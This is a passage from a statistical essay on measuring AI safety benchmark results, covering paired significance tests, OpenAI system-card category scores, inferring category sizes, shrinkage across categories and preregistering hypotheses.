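| 4% | 1,140 | 385 |
| 6% | 370 | 190 |
| 10% | 135 | 90 |

If the two models' failures overlap only by chance, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed, and detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% still takes about 1,140. Doing this in all 40 categories would take about 45,600 prompts, or 15,400 in the best case. With 25 prompts per model, Fisher's test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% only if the new rate is at least about 33%.

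### A resolution check for leaderboards

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes reporting whether a test is large enough for the gap it shows. The resolution ratio q divides the number of shared prompts, N, by the number that the paired formula requires for a gap as large as the observed one:

q = N/N*

A gap is resolved if q is at least 1. On the 10,042 questions of the reasoning test HellaSwag, Gemma 7B scored 0.46 points higher than Llama 3 8B. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions, and Llama alone on 249. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. Reliably detecting such a small gap would take 20,255 questions, so q is about 0.5 and the gap is unresolved.

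Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four tests, and 11 were unresolved. These 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. The unpaired formula typically required about twice as many questions as the paired one.

Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio adds no information to the test statistic. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has a q of about 0.49, because significance requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors and the target requires 2.80. In a small category, the observed gap is also mostly noise, which makes it a poor basis for the calculation. The formula is more useful before the test, when the evaluator can choose the smallest rise in failures that would matter and calculate how many prompts are needed to detect it.

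Kotawala also compared the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions. Four of the gaps were unresolved, and this rose to six after a correction for clustering within the exam's 14 subjects. One of the newly unresolved gaps was 6.6 points. Because this gap was concentrated in certain subjects, the correction raised the number of questions needed to resolve it from 433 to 13,621.

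That correction makes sense if the 14 subjects represent a wider range the exam could have covered. But if a user cares about these particular subjects, the uneven gap helps show where one model is better. Comparing the models subject by subject is then more useful, provided each subject has enough questions.

### OpenAI's category tables

OpenAI compares its models on Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations that resemble real use. A language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's content policy. A score of 0.9 means a failure rate of 10%.

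OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the faster of two main GPT-5 models, with its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes the declines in scores for non-violent hate, threatening harassment and sexual content about minors to "natural noise in the evaluation". It describes the declines for threatening hate and sexual exploitation, and improvements in two categories of illicit behaviour, as statistically significant.

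OpenAI qualifies both significant declines. Its researchers read the responses on sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be low in severity, which is useful because a statistical test can't measure severity. For threatening hate, OpenAI notes that another of its models, o4-mini, has a similar score of 0.724. This is less reassuring, because it doesn't show whether gpt-5-main is worse than GPT-4o.

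Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported these scores for its reasoning models.

| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 0.865 | 0.860 | −0.5 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | +3.4 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | −6.8 |
| Sexual | 0.906 | 0.895 | −1.1 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
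| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | −4.4 |
| Violence | 0.946 | 0.930 | −1.6 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | −5.2 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.954 | 0.934 | −2.0 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.959 | 0.958 | −0.1 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 | −2.9 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | +21.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | −2.7 |

OpenAI calls the models' safety performance comparable, with "light regressions" for harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. But the failure rate for sexual content about minors more than doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%. Of the 12 scores that changed, ten went down. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is only weak evidence of a general decline, because the idea for the calculation came from looking at these same scores and the categories may not be independent.

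The choice of conversations also favours new models, because OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so even an unchanged model would tend to do better on a second attempt. An improvement on such a set is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than a decline of the same size.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes that GPT-5.4 is generally on par with GPT-5.2, with significant improvements in self-harm and non-violent illicit behaviour, where the score rose from 0.923 to 1.000. The largest change was in violence, where the score fell by 7.8 points and the failure rate nearly doubled. OpenAI does not discuss this fall beside the table. Violence was also one of three categories out of 11 that declined slightly in a separate estimate based on typical user conversations.

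The later card for GPT-5.5 makes these comparisons look less stable. In it, OpenAI repeats the GPT-5.4 scores but gives different ones for GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2, in the GPT-5.4 card | GPT-5.2, in the GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.4, in both cards | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
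| Self-harm | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Sexual | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| Violence | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |

With the later scores for GPT-5.2, the declines in hate and in sexual content about minors become improvements, and the decline in violence shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.6. OpenAI warns that its evaluations vary somewhat and that scores for older models come from their latest versions. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the evaluations or the model changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions of GPT-5, but that the system card does not specify which one OpenAI tested.

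OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows, so the apparent decline was a grading error.

In the cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI does not state how many conversations each of these categories contains, which significance test it used, or whether it corrected for the number of categories. Without a correction, 13 independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 49% chance of at least one false alarm.

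### Estimating category sizes from decimals

The scores sometimes contain clues to the missing sizes. In the GPT-5.1 card, the extremism scores below 1.000 are 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989. These match 83, 88 and 89 acceptable responses out of 90, and no other total below 179 fits all three. If the category has 90 responses, each one is worth 1.1 points. The match could be a coincidence, but three arbitrary decimals would all fit some total up to 90 less than 2% of the time.

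The same method works for other categories in that card.

| Category | Scores below 1.000 | Smallest number of responses that fits | Value of one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.966 | 29 | 3.4 points |
| Extremism | 0.922, 0.978, 0.989 | 90 | 1.1 points |
| Violence | 0.829, 0.930, 0.938, 0.946, 0.953 | 129 | 0.8 points |
| Sexual/minors | 0.862, 0.901, 0.953, 0.957, 0.961 | 232 | 0.4 points |

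These sizes are inferences, and larger numbers also fit. The estimate for personal data is especially weak because it rests on a single score. If OpenAI averaged several runs, the method would count responses instead of conversations, and 90 responses might come from 30 conversations run three times each. The method would fail if OpenAI weighted the conversations or graded different numbers of responses for different models. Two self-harm intent scores, 0.959 and 0.958, are so close that they would require more than 500 responses per model unless the number graded differed between models.

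The category for sexual content about minors has an estimated 232 responses, which allows a rough test. At that size, the scores would correspond to 11 failures for GPT-5 Thinking and 23 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. If the newer model repeated all 11 failures, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.0005. If the models had no failures in common, it would give 0.058. OpenAI has the response-level results and could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many prompts only GPT-5 Thinking failed and how many only GPT-5.1 Thinking failed.

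The decimals can also show that a test set has changed. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which appeared 16 days before the GPT-5.1 card, the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model score 0.933 and 0.925 on extremism. A set of 90 can't produce 0.925, and the smallest set size that fits both scores is 120. In the GPT-5.1 card, the same two versions score 0.922 and 0.978. The October version went from slightly worse than the August version to clearly better, probably because OpenAI changed the conversations, the grading or the number of runs.

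If a change is reported as significant, the category must also have a minimum number of responses. GPT-5.4's self-harm score rose by 3.4 points. For that rise to be significant in an exact paired test, it must equal at least six responses, so the category must have at least about 180, assuming one response per conversation. If the violence category were that large, its 7.8-point decline would be significant in an unpaired test, which would need only about 140 responses per model.

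But the violence category may be much smaller. The four violence scores in the GPT-5.5 card are all consistent with a set of 65 responses. In a set of that size, a decline of 7.8 points is about five responses, which is too few to be statistically significant in the exact paired test, no matter how the two models' failures overlap. In an unpaired comparison of the same size, the failure rate would have to rise from 9% to about 27% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

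### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on image-based tests, except in the hate category. OpenAI describes that regression as "not statistically significant". In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that most regressions were not significant but did not specify which.

As with differences between categories, a non-significant decline is not evidence that nothing has changed. The extremism score fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5, but whether that decline is significant depends on the number of conversations in the category, which is missing. GPT-5.4 had no failures, so if both models faced the same conversations, their results differ only where GPT-5.5 failed. A score of 0.925 could be three failures in 40 conversations, with a p-value of 0.25, or six in 80, with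 a p-value of 0.03.

A confidence interval for the difference is more informative, because it shows which declines remain plausible. For shared prompts, evaluators can use the formula by Bonett and Price that did well in Arawjo's simulations. It adds one made-up disagreement in each direction, so that a category with no disagreements does not get an interval of zero width:

D = (b − c)/(n + 2)

interval = D ± 1.96 × √(((b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − D²)/(n + 2))

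None of the following invented results is significant.

| Prompts | Old model's failures | New model's failures | b and c | 95% interval for the rise in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −10 to +10 points |
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 | −12 to +20 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 42 | 22 and 20 | −1.1 to +1.5 points |

A large decline is implausible in the category of 1,000 prompts but plausible in the two small categories, even when both models have perfect scores. Intervals are just as useful when a result is significant. In the earlier example, where the new model repeated both of the old model's failures and failed six more of the 25 prompts, the interval runs from 3 to 41 points. The new model is probably worse, but the decline could be anywhere from slight to disastrous.

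In the Astra card, OpenAI already reports 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak tests. Reporting intervals for the differences between models in each category would also let readers see how large a regression is consistent with the data.

A non-inferiority test is the appropriate method for claiming that a model has not become worse. Medical researchers use it to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest rise in the failure rate that would be acceptable. The new model passes if the whole interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the model passes in the category of 1,000 prompts and fails in both small ones.

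A smaller category makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, whereas with an ordinary significance test it makes it easier to report no significant regression. If both models have a true failure rate of 2% and are tested on separate sets of prompts, an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin requires about 770 prompts per model. Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many.

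The right margin depends on the harm. Two extra failures per hundred requests might be tolerable for unlicensed legal advice but not for instructions for self-harm. A developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward can make almost any model pass.

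## Borrowing information across categories

A category of 25 prompts is too small for most of these comparisons, and writing hundreds more prompts for each of 40 categories is expensive. But the evaluator has 975 prompts from the other categories, which contain some information about this one. If the model fails about 2% of the time in nearly every other category, a true rate of 12% in this one is unlikely, and a sensible estimate lies between the two. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, or partial pooling.

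### How far to pull a score

The shrunken estimate is a weighted average of the category's own rate and the overall rate:

estimate = g × category's rate + (1 − g) × overall rate

The weight g depends on s², the variance of the underlying rates between categories, and on d, the sampling variance of the category's score (its standard error squared):

g = s²/(s² + d)

The total variance of the observed rates is s² + d, and g is the share of it that comes from real differences between categories. If all categories have the same underlying rate, s² is zero and every category's estimate equals the overall rate. If the underlying rates differ widely or a category's score is precise, g is close to one and the category's estimate is close to its own score.

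The evaluator can't observe s², but she can estimate it by subtraction. In squared percentage points, the 40 observed rates in the invented example have a variance of 9.015. Sampling noise at the overall rate of 2.1% accounts for 2.1 × 97.9/25 = 8.224. That leaves 0.791 for s², so s is about 0.9 points and g is 0.791/9.015, or 0.088. The worst category's estimate is then

0.088 × 12% + 0.912 × 2.1% ≈ 3.0%

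Shrinkage raises the estimated failure rate of a category with no failures from 0% to 1.9%. The true rate here is 2% in every category, so the estimates can be checked against it. The root mean squared error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the true rate, drops from 3.0 percentage points for the raw scores to 0.3 for the shrunken ones. The true rates of real categories differ, so the gain is usually much smaller.

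A larger s would leave the scores further apart.

| Real spread between categories (s) | Weight on own score (g) | Estimate after 3 failures in 25 | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 points | 0.09 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 points | 0.33 | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 points | 0.52 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 points | 0.75 | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Forty sparse categories give a very imprecise estimate of s, so one response can decide whether the chart looks flat or has an outlier. Suppose one of the worst category's three failures had occurred in a category with none. The subtraction would give a negative number, which analysts round up to zero, and all 40 estimates would be 2.1%. If instead the worst category had a fourth failure and a category with one failure had none, s would double to 1.8 points and the worst category's estimate would be 6%.

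When the categories have equal underlying failure rates and there are 21 failures, the estimate of s is zero about 63% of the time. But a low estimate does not rule out real differences, just as a non-significant homogeneity test does not. If the underlying rates followed an exponential distribution with a mean and s of 2.1 percentage points each, about one category in eleven would have a failure rate above 5%, yet about one test in five would still produce scores as even as those in the example.

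Empirical Bayes methods plug in a single estimate of s. A fully Bayesian analysis gives s a prior and averages over its plausible values, so the category estimates reflect the uncertainty about s. With so few failures, the choice of prior noticeably affects these estimates.

### Better targets than the overall average

An evaluator who has information about each category can pull the category's score toward a prediction instead of the overall average. Fogliato and colleagues used regression to predict scores for question topics from inputs that included a numerical summary of the topic's text, which of four small language models was answering, and that model's confidence in its answers. They then used the same weighting formula, with s² measuring how far the true scores lie from the predictions.

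On small samples from multiple-choice tests, the method's average squared error was 30% lower than using the topics' own averages and 20% lower than using the predictions alone. The 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The confidence intervals were 20% narrower on average. They contained the true score more than 90% of the time on most tests, though in some cases this was slightly below the intended 95%.

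The topic descriptions contributed little. Removing the model's identity or its confidence increased error the most, which suggests that the method mainly borrowed information about each model's general ability. The method also helped little where topics already had many questions. On text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, the plain average had a squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 after shrinkage.

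Categories that share attributes can borrow from one another more selectively. Herlihy and colleagues predicted each patient subgroup's score from an overall level, separate effects for gender, age and ethnicity, an effect for that exact combination, and a few facts about medical history. The six Hispanic women over 80 in their sample could thus borrow from other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. Their method, structured regression, chooses the effects that minimise

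sum over groups of (prediction − observed score)²/sampling variance + λ × sum of the sizes of the effects

The penalty λ controls how much information each group's estimate borrows from the other groups. When λ is zero, each group's effect can reproduce its raw score exactly. A very large λ forces the effects to zero, so every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

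In a test on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, structured regression estimated six performance measures much more accurately than the raw scores did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and kept close to their stated coverage. Two simpler shrinkage methods did about as well overall. Structured regression tended to be best for small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones, so most of the benefit came from borrowing information across groups rather than from the choice of method.

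*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds the same layers of attributes into a bell-curve prior. It sets each layer's variance with a formula that estimates the method's error from the sample itself, which avoids holding back scarce data for tuning. The method needs only the group averages and counts, and can also use other organisations' evaluations of the same AI system.

Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and evaluated it separately in 50 other states and territories. Borrowing information across them halved the typical error and improved 48 of the 50 estimates. On 20 sets of speech recordings, borrowing reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 compared with raw averages. The speech test favoured borrowing because the researchers had reassigned about half of the recordings to random sets, which made the sets more alike. However,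 their method also outperformed its competitors when they left the original sets intact.

### Why a common average may barely help

The improvement can come almost entirely from the extra information. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 task types from five benchmarks. They drew 100 samples, each with about 27 graded questions per task type. They had phi-4's result on every question, so they could compute the error of each estimate.

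They also had three kinds of extra information about each question. One was its historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. The other two were the answers of a single earlier model, either a mathematics specialist or a small generalist. They used this information in two ways:

1. They adjusted each raw score for the luck of the draw. If the 27 sampled questions were easier than the task type as a whole, they lowered the score by an amount that depended on how well difficulty predicted phi-4's answers.
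2. They predicted each task type's accuracy from its average difficulty and pulled the adjusted score toward that prediction, using the weight g.

Finally, they added a category tree, with one effect for each of the five benchmarks and another for each task type within them. The estimate for a task type could then borrow more information from other task types in the same benchmark. The next table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, after they added each component.

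| Estimate | Historical difficulty | Mathematics specialist | Small generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pulled toward a common average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Also adjusted for the sampled questions | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Pulled toward a prediction for the task type | 6.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| With the category tree | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Pulling the scores toward a common average reduced the error by only 2%. Such shrinkage works best when categories are alike, as in the invented example, but these task types differed. With ideal weights, shrinkage multiplies the squared error by g. If the true accuracies varied by 25 points and the typical sampling error was 8.2 points, g would be 0.90, and the typical error would fall by 5%.

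Using historical difficulty and the tree reduced the error by 28%, from 0.082 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grading twice as many questions, without a statistical model, reduced it to 0.056, so the extra information helped nearly as much as doubling the sample. But a new safety test has no results from 2,200 earlier models to draw on, and the weaker sources of information helped much less. One popular method, which uses the earlier model's answers without tuning how much weight they get, raised the error to about 0.105.

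Rare failures cause a further problem when d is estimated separately for each task type, as Kawano and colleagues did. If all the sampled answers in a task type get the same grade, the estimate of d is zero, so g is one and the score doesn't shrink. Kawano and colleagues left such task types out of their results. After they had excluded one that phi-4 always answered correctly, this removed an average of 0.6 out of 34 task types per sample. In the invented safety test, the same rule would exclude the 24 categories with no failures. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating d from the overall failure rate, as in the example, or by pooling variance across groups, as Herlihy and colleagues did.

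A category tree doesn't always help. Kawano and colleagues also studied users' ratings, from 1 to 100, of 68,371 responses by 21 language models. They divided the responses into 63 combinations of model and conversation type. An AI judge scored every response for about six dollars in total. Using the judge's scores, facts such as response length, and 10% of the user ratings, they reduced the error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the sparsest quarter of the combinations, the average interval in one sample narrowed from 15 points to 7. Adding the tree to this method raised the error from 1.5 points to 1.7.

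An evaluator would not know the true error, so Kawano and colleagues developed a version of cross-validation that corrects for noise in the held-out ratings. It overestimated the chosen method's error by 7%, while ordinary cross-validation gave an estimate four times too large.

### Models of individual answers

Instead of adjusting finished category scores, an evaluator can model every answer. A generalized linear mixed model does this on the scale of log-odds, where p is the probability of failure:

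ln(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + category effect + prompt effect

The model treats the category effects as draws from one distribution and estimates its spread, which shrinks the estimates for the noisiest categories the most. Estimates on the model's scale always convert back to rates between 0% and 100%. A category with no failures also needs no separate variance estimate, which would be misleadingly zero.

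*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, recommends wider use of these statistical models. It applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the accuracy estimates were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. The statistical models require extra assumptions about the questions, only some of which an evaluator can check.

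These statistical models also separate data noise from prediction noise. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about data tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and more from repeated runs on the logic task.

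*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to a much sparser collection of results. It covers 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions). Its 29,923 results fill less than 4% of the possible combinations of task, model and scaffold, so the analysis relies on partial pooling to estimate the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute has also developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluations, including those with very little data.

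### Borrowing along a scale of task length

Categories with a natural order can borrow mainly from their neighbours. METR does this with task length. For each task, it estimates how long a skilled person would need, and it then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the task's length, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. All 228 tasks help determine h and b, so METR does not need a reliable score for every range of lengths.

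For a model with a one-hour horizon, there are many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. But only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. If a strong model passed three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%. The curve narrows this range by using results from shorter tasks, but if the model passes nearly all of them, those results give little indication of the task length at which its success rate will fall to 50%.

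Suppose the five longest tasks each take 20 hours, b is 1, and the shorter tasks are so easy for the model that they no longer affect the estimated horizon, h. Passing three of the five gives a best estimate of 30 hours, and passing four gives 80. If the model passes all five, the plausible horizons have no upper limit. A model with a 20-hour horizon would have a 3% chance of passing them all, compared with 78% for a 400-hour horizon and 98% for a 4,000-hour one. Passing all five is therefore strong evidence against short horizons but can't distinguish long ones, so the interval extends much further up than down.

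Fitting the curve also assumes that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer. If a model handled 12-hour tasks well but lost track of its work after 16 hours, results from 12-hour tasks would make the longest ones look easier than they are. Five tasks might be too few to reveal the mistake.

### Pooling instead of corrections

Shrinkage is also a way to deal with false alarms when an evaluator examines many categories. Bonferroni's method and similar corrections leave each score unchanged and widen its interval. In *Why we (usually) don’t have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008) instead recommend a multilevel model, which moves the scores toward each other. They argue that this makes the estimates more efficient, especially when groups differ little, which is also when false alarms are the greatest concern.

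If the distributions are bell curves and s is known, the variance of a shrunken estimate's remaining error is s²(1 − g). In the invented example, if s is 0.9 points, the worst category's 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.6%, which includes the overall rate of 2.1%. A category would need six failures for its interval to exclude the overall rate, one more than Bonferroni's method requires. If s were 3 points, three failures would be enough, the same as in an uncorrected test. The model requires more failures when the categories appear similar and fewer when they appear different, whereas Bonferroni's limit depends only on the number of categories.

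*Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) makes the same point about groups that hardly differ. A Bayesian analysis of such groups almost never yields a confident claim about the direction of a difference, while an ordinary 5% test produces one about 5% of the time.

This guarantee depends on the right prior and data model, and s is hard to estimate from sparse categories. It also covers only the comparisons inside the model. Gelman (2017) advises analysts to put all their comparisons into one hierarchical model instead of selecting a few and correcting their p-values. If an evaluator tries several graders or definitions of failure and models only the most interesting version, the model cannot correct for that selection. Gelman was still concerned about multiple comparisons in a 2014 post, *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (Gelman, 2014),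 which contrasts his earlier reassurance with a newer paper on how the problem can arise even without deliberate fishing for results.

### Hiding a dangerous category

Shrinkage reduces the average error across categories, but a safety team may care mostly about the worst category. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates toward "less disparity", which could make a system look fairer than it is. In a safety test, the same bias could make a dangerous category look ordinary.

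Suppose the worst of the 40 categories has a true failure rate of 20% and shows five failures in 25 prompts, while the other 39 keep their scores from the example. The estimated s rises to 2.4 points, and g to 0.39. The shrunken estimate for the worst category is 9.2%, less than half its true rate. If the category had by chance shown only three failures, its estimate would have been 3%.

The problem arises partly because extreme categories are very unlikely under a bell curve. A distribution with heavier tails allows for a few. In a simple version, the evaluator might assume that the AI fails 20% of the time in one category in 40 and 2% of the time in the rest. She can then calculate which group a category probably belongs to from how likely its result would be at each rate.

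| Failures in 25 prompts | Raw score | Bell-curve model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.2% | 19.6% |

The two-group model leaves the worst category almost unchanged and pulls the others close to 2%. The bell-curve model shrinks the outlier too much and, because the outlier inflates s, shrinks the others too little. The comparison favors the two-group model because its rates match the ones underlying this example. For a category with five failures, the two-group estimate is fairly robust and would still be about 17% if only one category in 400 were dangerous. With three failures, the estimate depends heavily on how common dangerous categories are assumed to be. It is 6.1% if one category in 40 is dangerous and 2.5% if one in 400 is.

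If the developer trained the model separately to refuse requests about biological weapons, its failure rate for harassment may be a poor guide to its failure rate on those requests. The evaluator could limit the borrowing by giving such categories their own average or leaving them unpooled, though this would widen the intervals.

Another safeguard is to publish the raw and shrunken scores together, since either can mislead when categories differ in size. Gelman and Price showed that raw maps highlight too many thinly sampled counties and adjusted maps highlight too few, because adjustment moves small counties so close to the average that the highest values come disproportionately from well-sampled ones. The same happens with AI evaluation categories. The next table is based on underlying failure rates that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points,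 so 2.3% of categories have true rates above 30%.

| Prompts in the category | Chance that the raw score exceeds 30% | Chance that the shrunken score exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | almost none |
| 400 | 3% | 1.6% |

Readers will suspect problems in too many small categories if they see only the raw scores, and in almost none if they see only the shrunken scores. Printing the count, such as "3 of 25", beside the shrunken estimate and its interval makes both mistakes easier to spot.

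The probability that a category is dangerous is more useful for deciding what to investigate than any single estimate of its failure rate. In the two-group model with one dangerous category in 40, a category with three failures has a 23% chance of being the dangerous one. Its estimated failure rate is only 6.1%, but a 23% chance of a serious weakness is enough to justify reading the three failed transcripts and writing more prompts.

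## Hypotheses fixed before the results are seen

The evaluator in the invented example noticed her worst category because it had the tallest bar. Suppose she had instead written down, before running any prompts, that the model would fail more often on medical advice than elsewhere, and medical advice then had three failures in 25. Luck would explain the same result much less well. If all categories have a 2% failure rate, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 40 will have three or more failures, but only a 1.3% chance that medical advice will. Her written claim is a predetermined hypothesis. Recording such a claim in a dated public document before collecting data is called preregistration.

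### What naming a category gains

Testing only medical advice removes the need for a correction, so three failures in 25 are enough for significance, rather than five. If the underlying failure rate is 10%, this raises the evaluator's chance of detecting it from about 10% to 46%. In practice she wouldn't know the usual rate of 2%, but she could compare medical advice with the other categories, which have 18 failures in 975 prompts. Fisher's exact test gives nearly the same p-value, 0.014.

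She can also name several categories and correct only for those.

| Categories named in advance | Failures needed in 25 prompts | Chance of detecting a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 46% |
| 4 to 34 | 4 | 24% |
| 35 to 40 | 5 | 10% |

Naming a second or third category doesn't raise the number of failures each one needs here, because three chances of 1.3% add up to 3.9%, which is below 5%. A fourth would bring the total to 5.2%, so each category would need one more failure.

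Even if she names a single category in advance, she would miss a fivefold increase in its failure rate more often than not. In a category of ten prompts, the size used in SORRY-Bench, two failures would be significant, but a 10% failure rate would produce two or more only 26% of the time. Naming a category in advance also doesn't help her show that it is unusually safe, because a perfect score on 25 prompts is too common at a 2% failure rate to be good evidence of a lower one.

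With 41 prompts in the named category, three failures would still be significant, and she would have a 79% chance of detecting a 10% failure rate. Without a named category, she would need about 100 prompts in each of the 40 categories for the same chance. Knowing which category matters also lets her give it more prompts. If she gave medical advice 100 of her 1,000 prompts and each of the others 23, she would detect a 10% failure rate in medical advice 94% of the time.

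### What to write down

A prediction that the model will "struggle with medical advice" leaves too much open. The next table shows what a usable version might contain.

| Decision | What she writes before the test | What she might otherwise change |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Medical advice | Switching to whichever category did worst |
| Boundaries | A list of the 25 prompts | Moving a borderline prompt about drug misuse in or out |
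| Direction | More failures than in the other categories | Presenting an unusually good score as the finding |
| Metric | Share of responses that recommend a dangerous dose or treatment | Also counting incomplete warnings |
| Test | One-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level | Trying other tests |
| Grader | An exact model version and its full instructions | Rewording the instructions |
| Exclusions | Retry empty responses once, then drop them; count refusals as passes | Dropping refusals, which raises the failure rate |

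The direction matters more when failures are common. If the model usually failed 20% of prompts, nine failures in 25 would be statistically significant in a test for high rates only, but a test for both high and low rates would require ten. The number of prompts must also be fixed in advance. If the evaluator added another 25 prompts whenever the first batch fell short of significance, and then applied the test to all 50, she would nearly double her chance of a false alarm, from 1.3% to 2.5%.

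Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends recording exact model versions, settings and the full text of every prompt. She also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Someone who tested fifteen wordings may have kept the one that happened to give the expected result, even if they did nothing wrong.

The wording of grading criteria is especially easy to change, so *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its pass and fail criteria, prompts and judge-model scripts before generating any data for the main experiment.

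The choice of grader can matter for one category even when it makes little difference on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares two judge models with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.59 and 0.60 averaged over all behaviours, but 0.71 and 0.89 on hallucination alone. The intervals around the hallucination figures overlap, so the judges may be equally good, but an evaluator free to pick the judge after seeing the results could choose between two hallucination scores.

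A fixed plan should not prevent anyone from correcting a mistake. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a scoring bug during a check of raw responses, and the bug had created a false gap of 48 percentage points. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows a good way to handle such errors. After finding that its code had discarded valid answers to four questions, the study ran the confirmatory tests with both the registered and the corrected predictions, and only one conclusion changed.

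### Redrawing categories after seeing the results

Category boundaries are often debatable, so an evaluator can easily find a sensible reason to move one. They might merge two categories that seem related, split one that seems too broad, or sort the prompts by length and look for a range where the model does badly. The table below shows how easily such searches find an apparent weakness when the model fails 2% of 1,000 prompts and its failure rate doesn't depend on topic or length.

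| What she looks for | Example | p-value if chosen in advance | Chance of finding one at least this bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst of 40 categories | 3 failures in 25 | 0.013 | 41% |
| The worst pair of categories, merged | 5 failures in 50 | 0.003 | 40% |
| The worst of 200 topics of five prompts | 2 failures in 5 | 0.004 | 54% |
| The worst 25 neighbouring prompts, sorted by length | 3 failures in 25 | 0.013 | about 70% |

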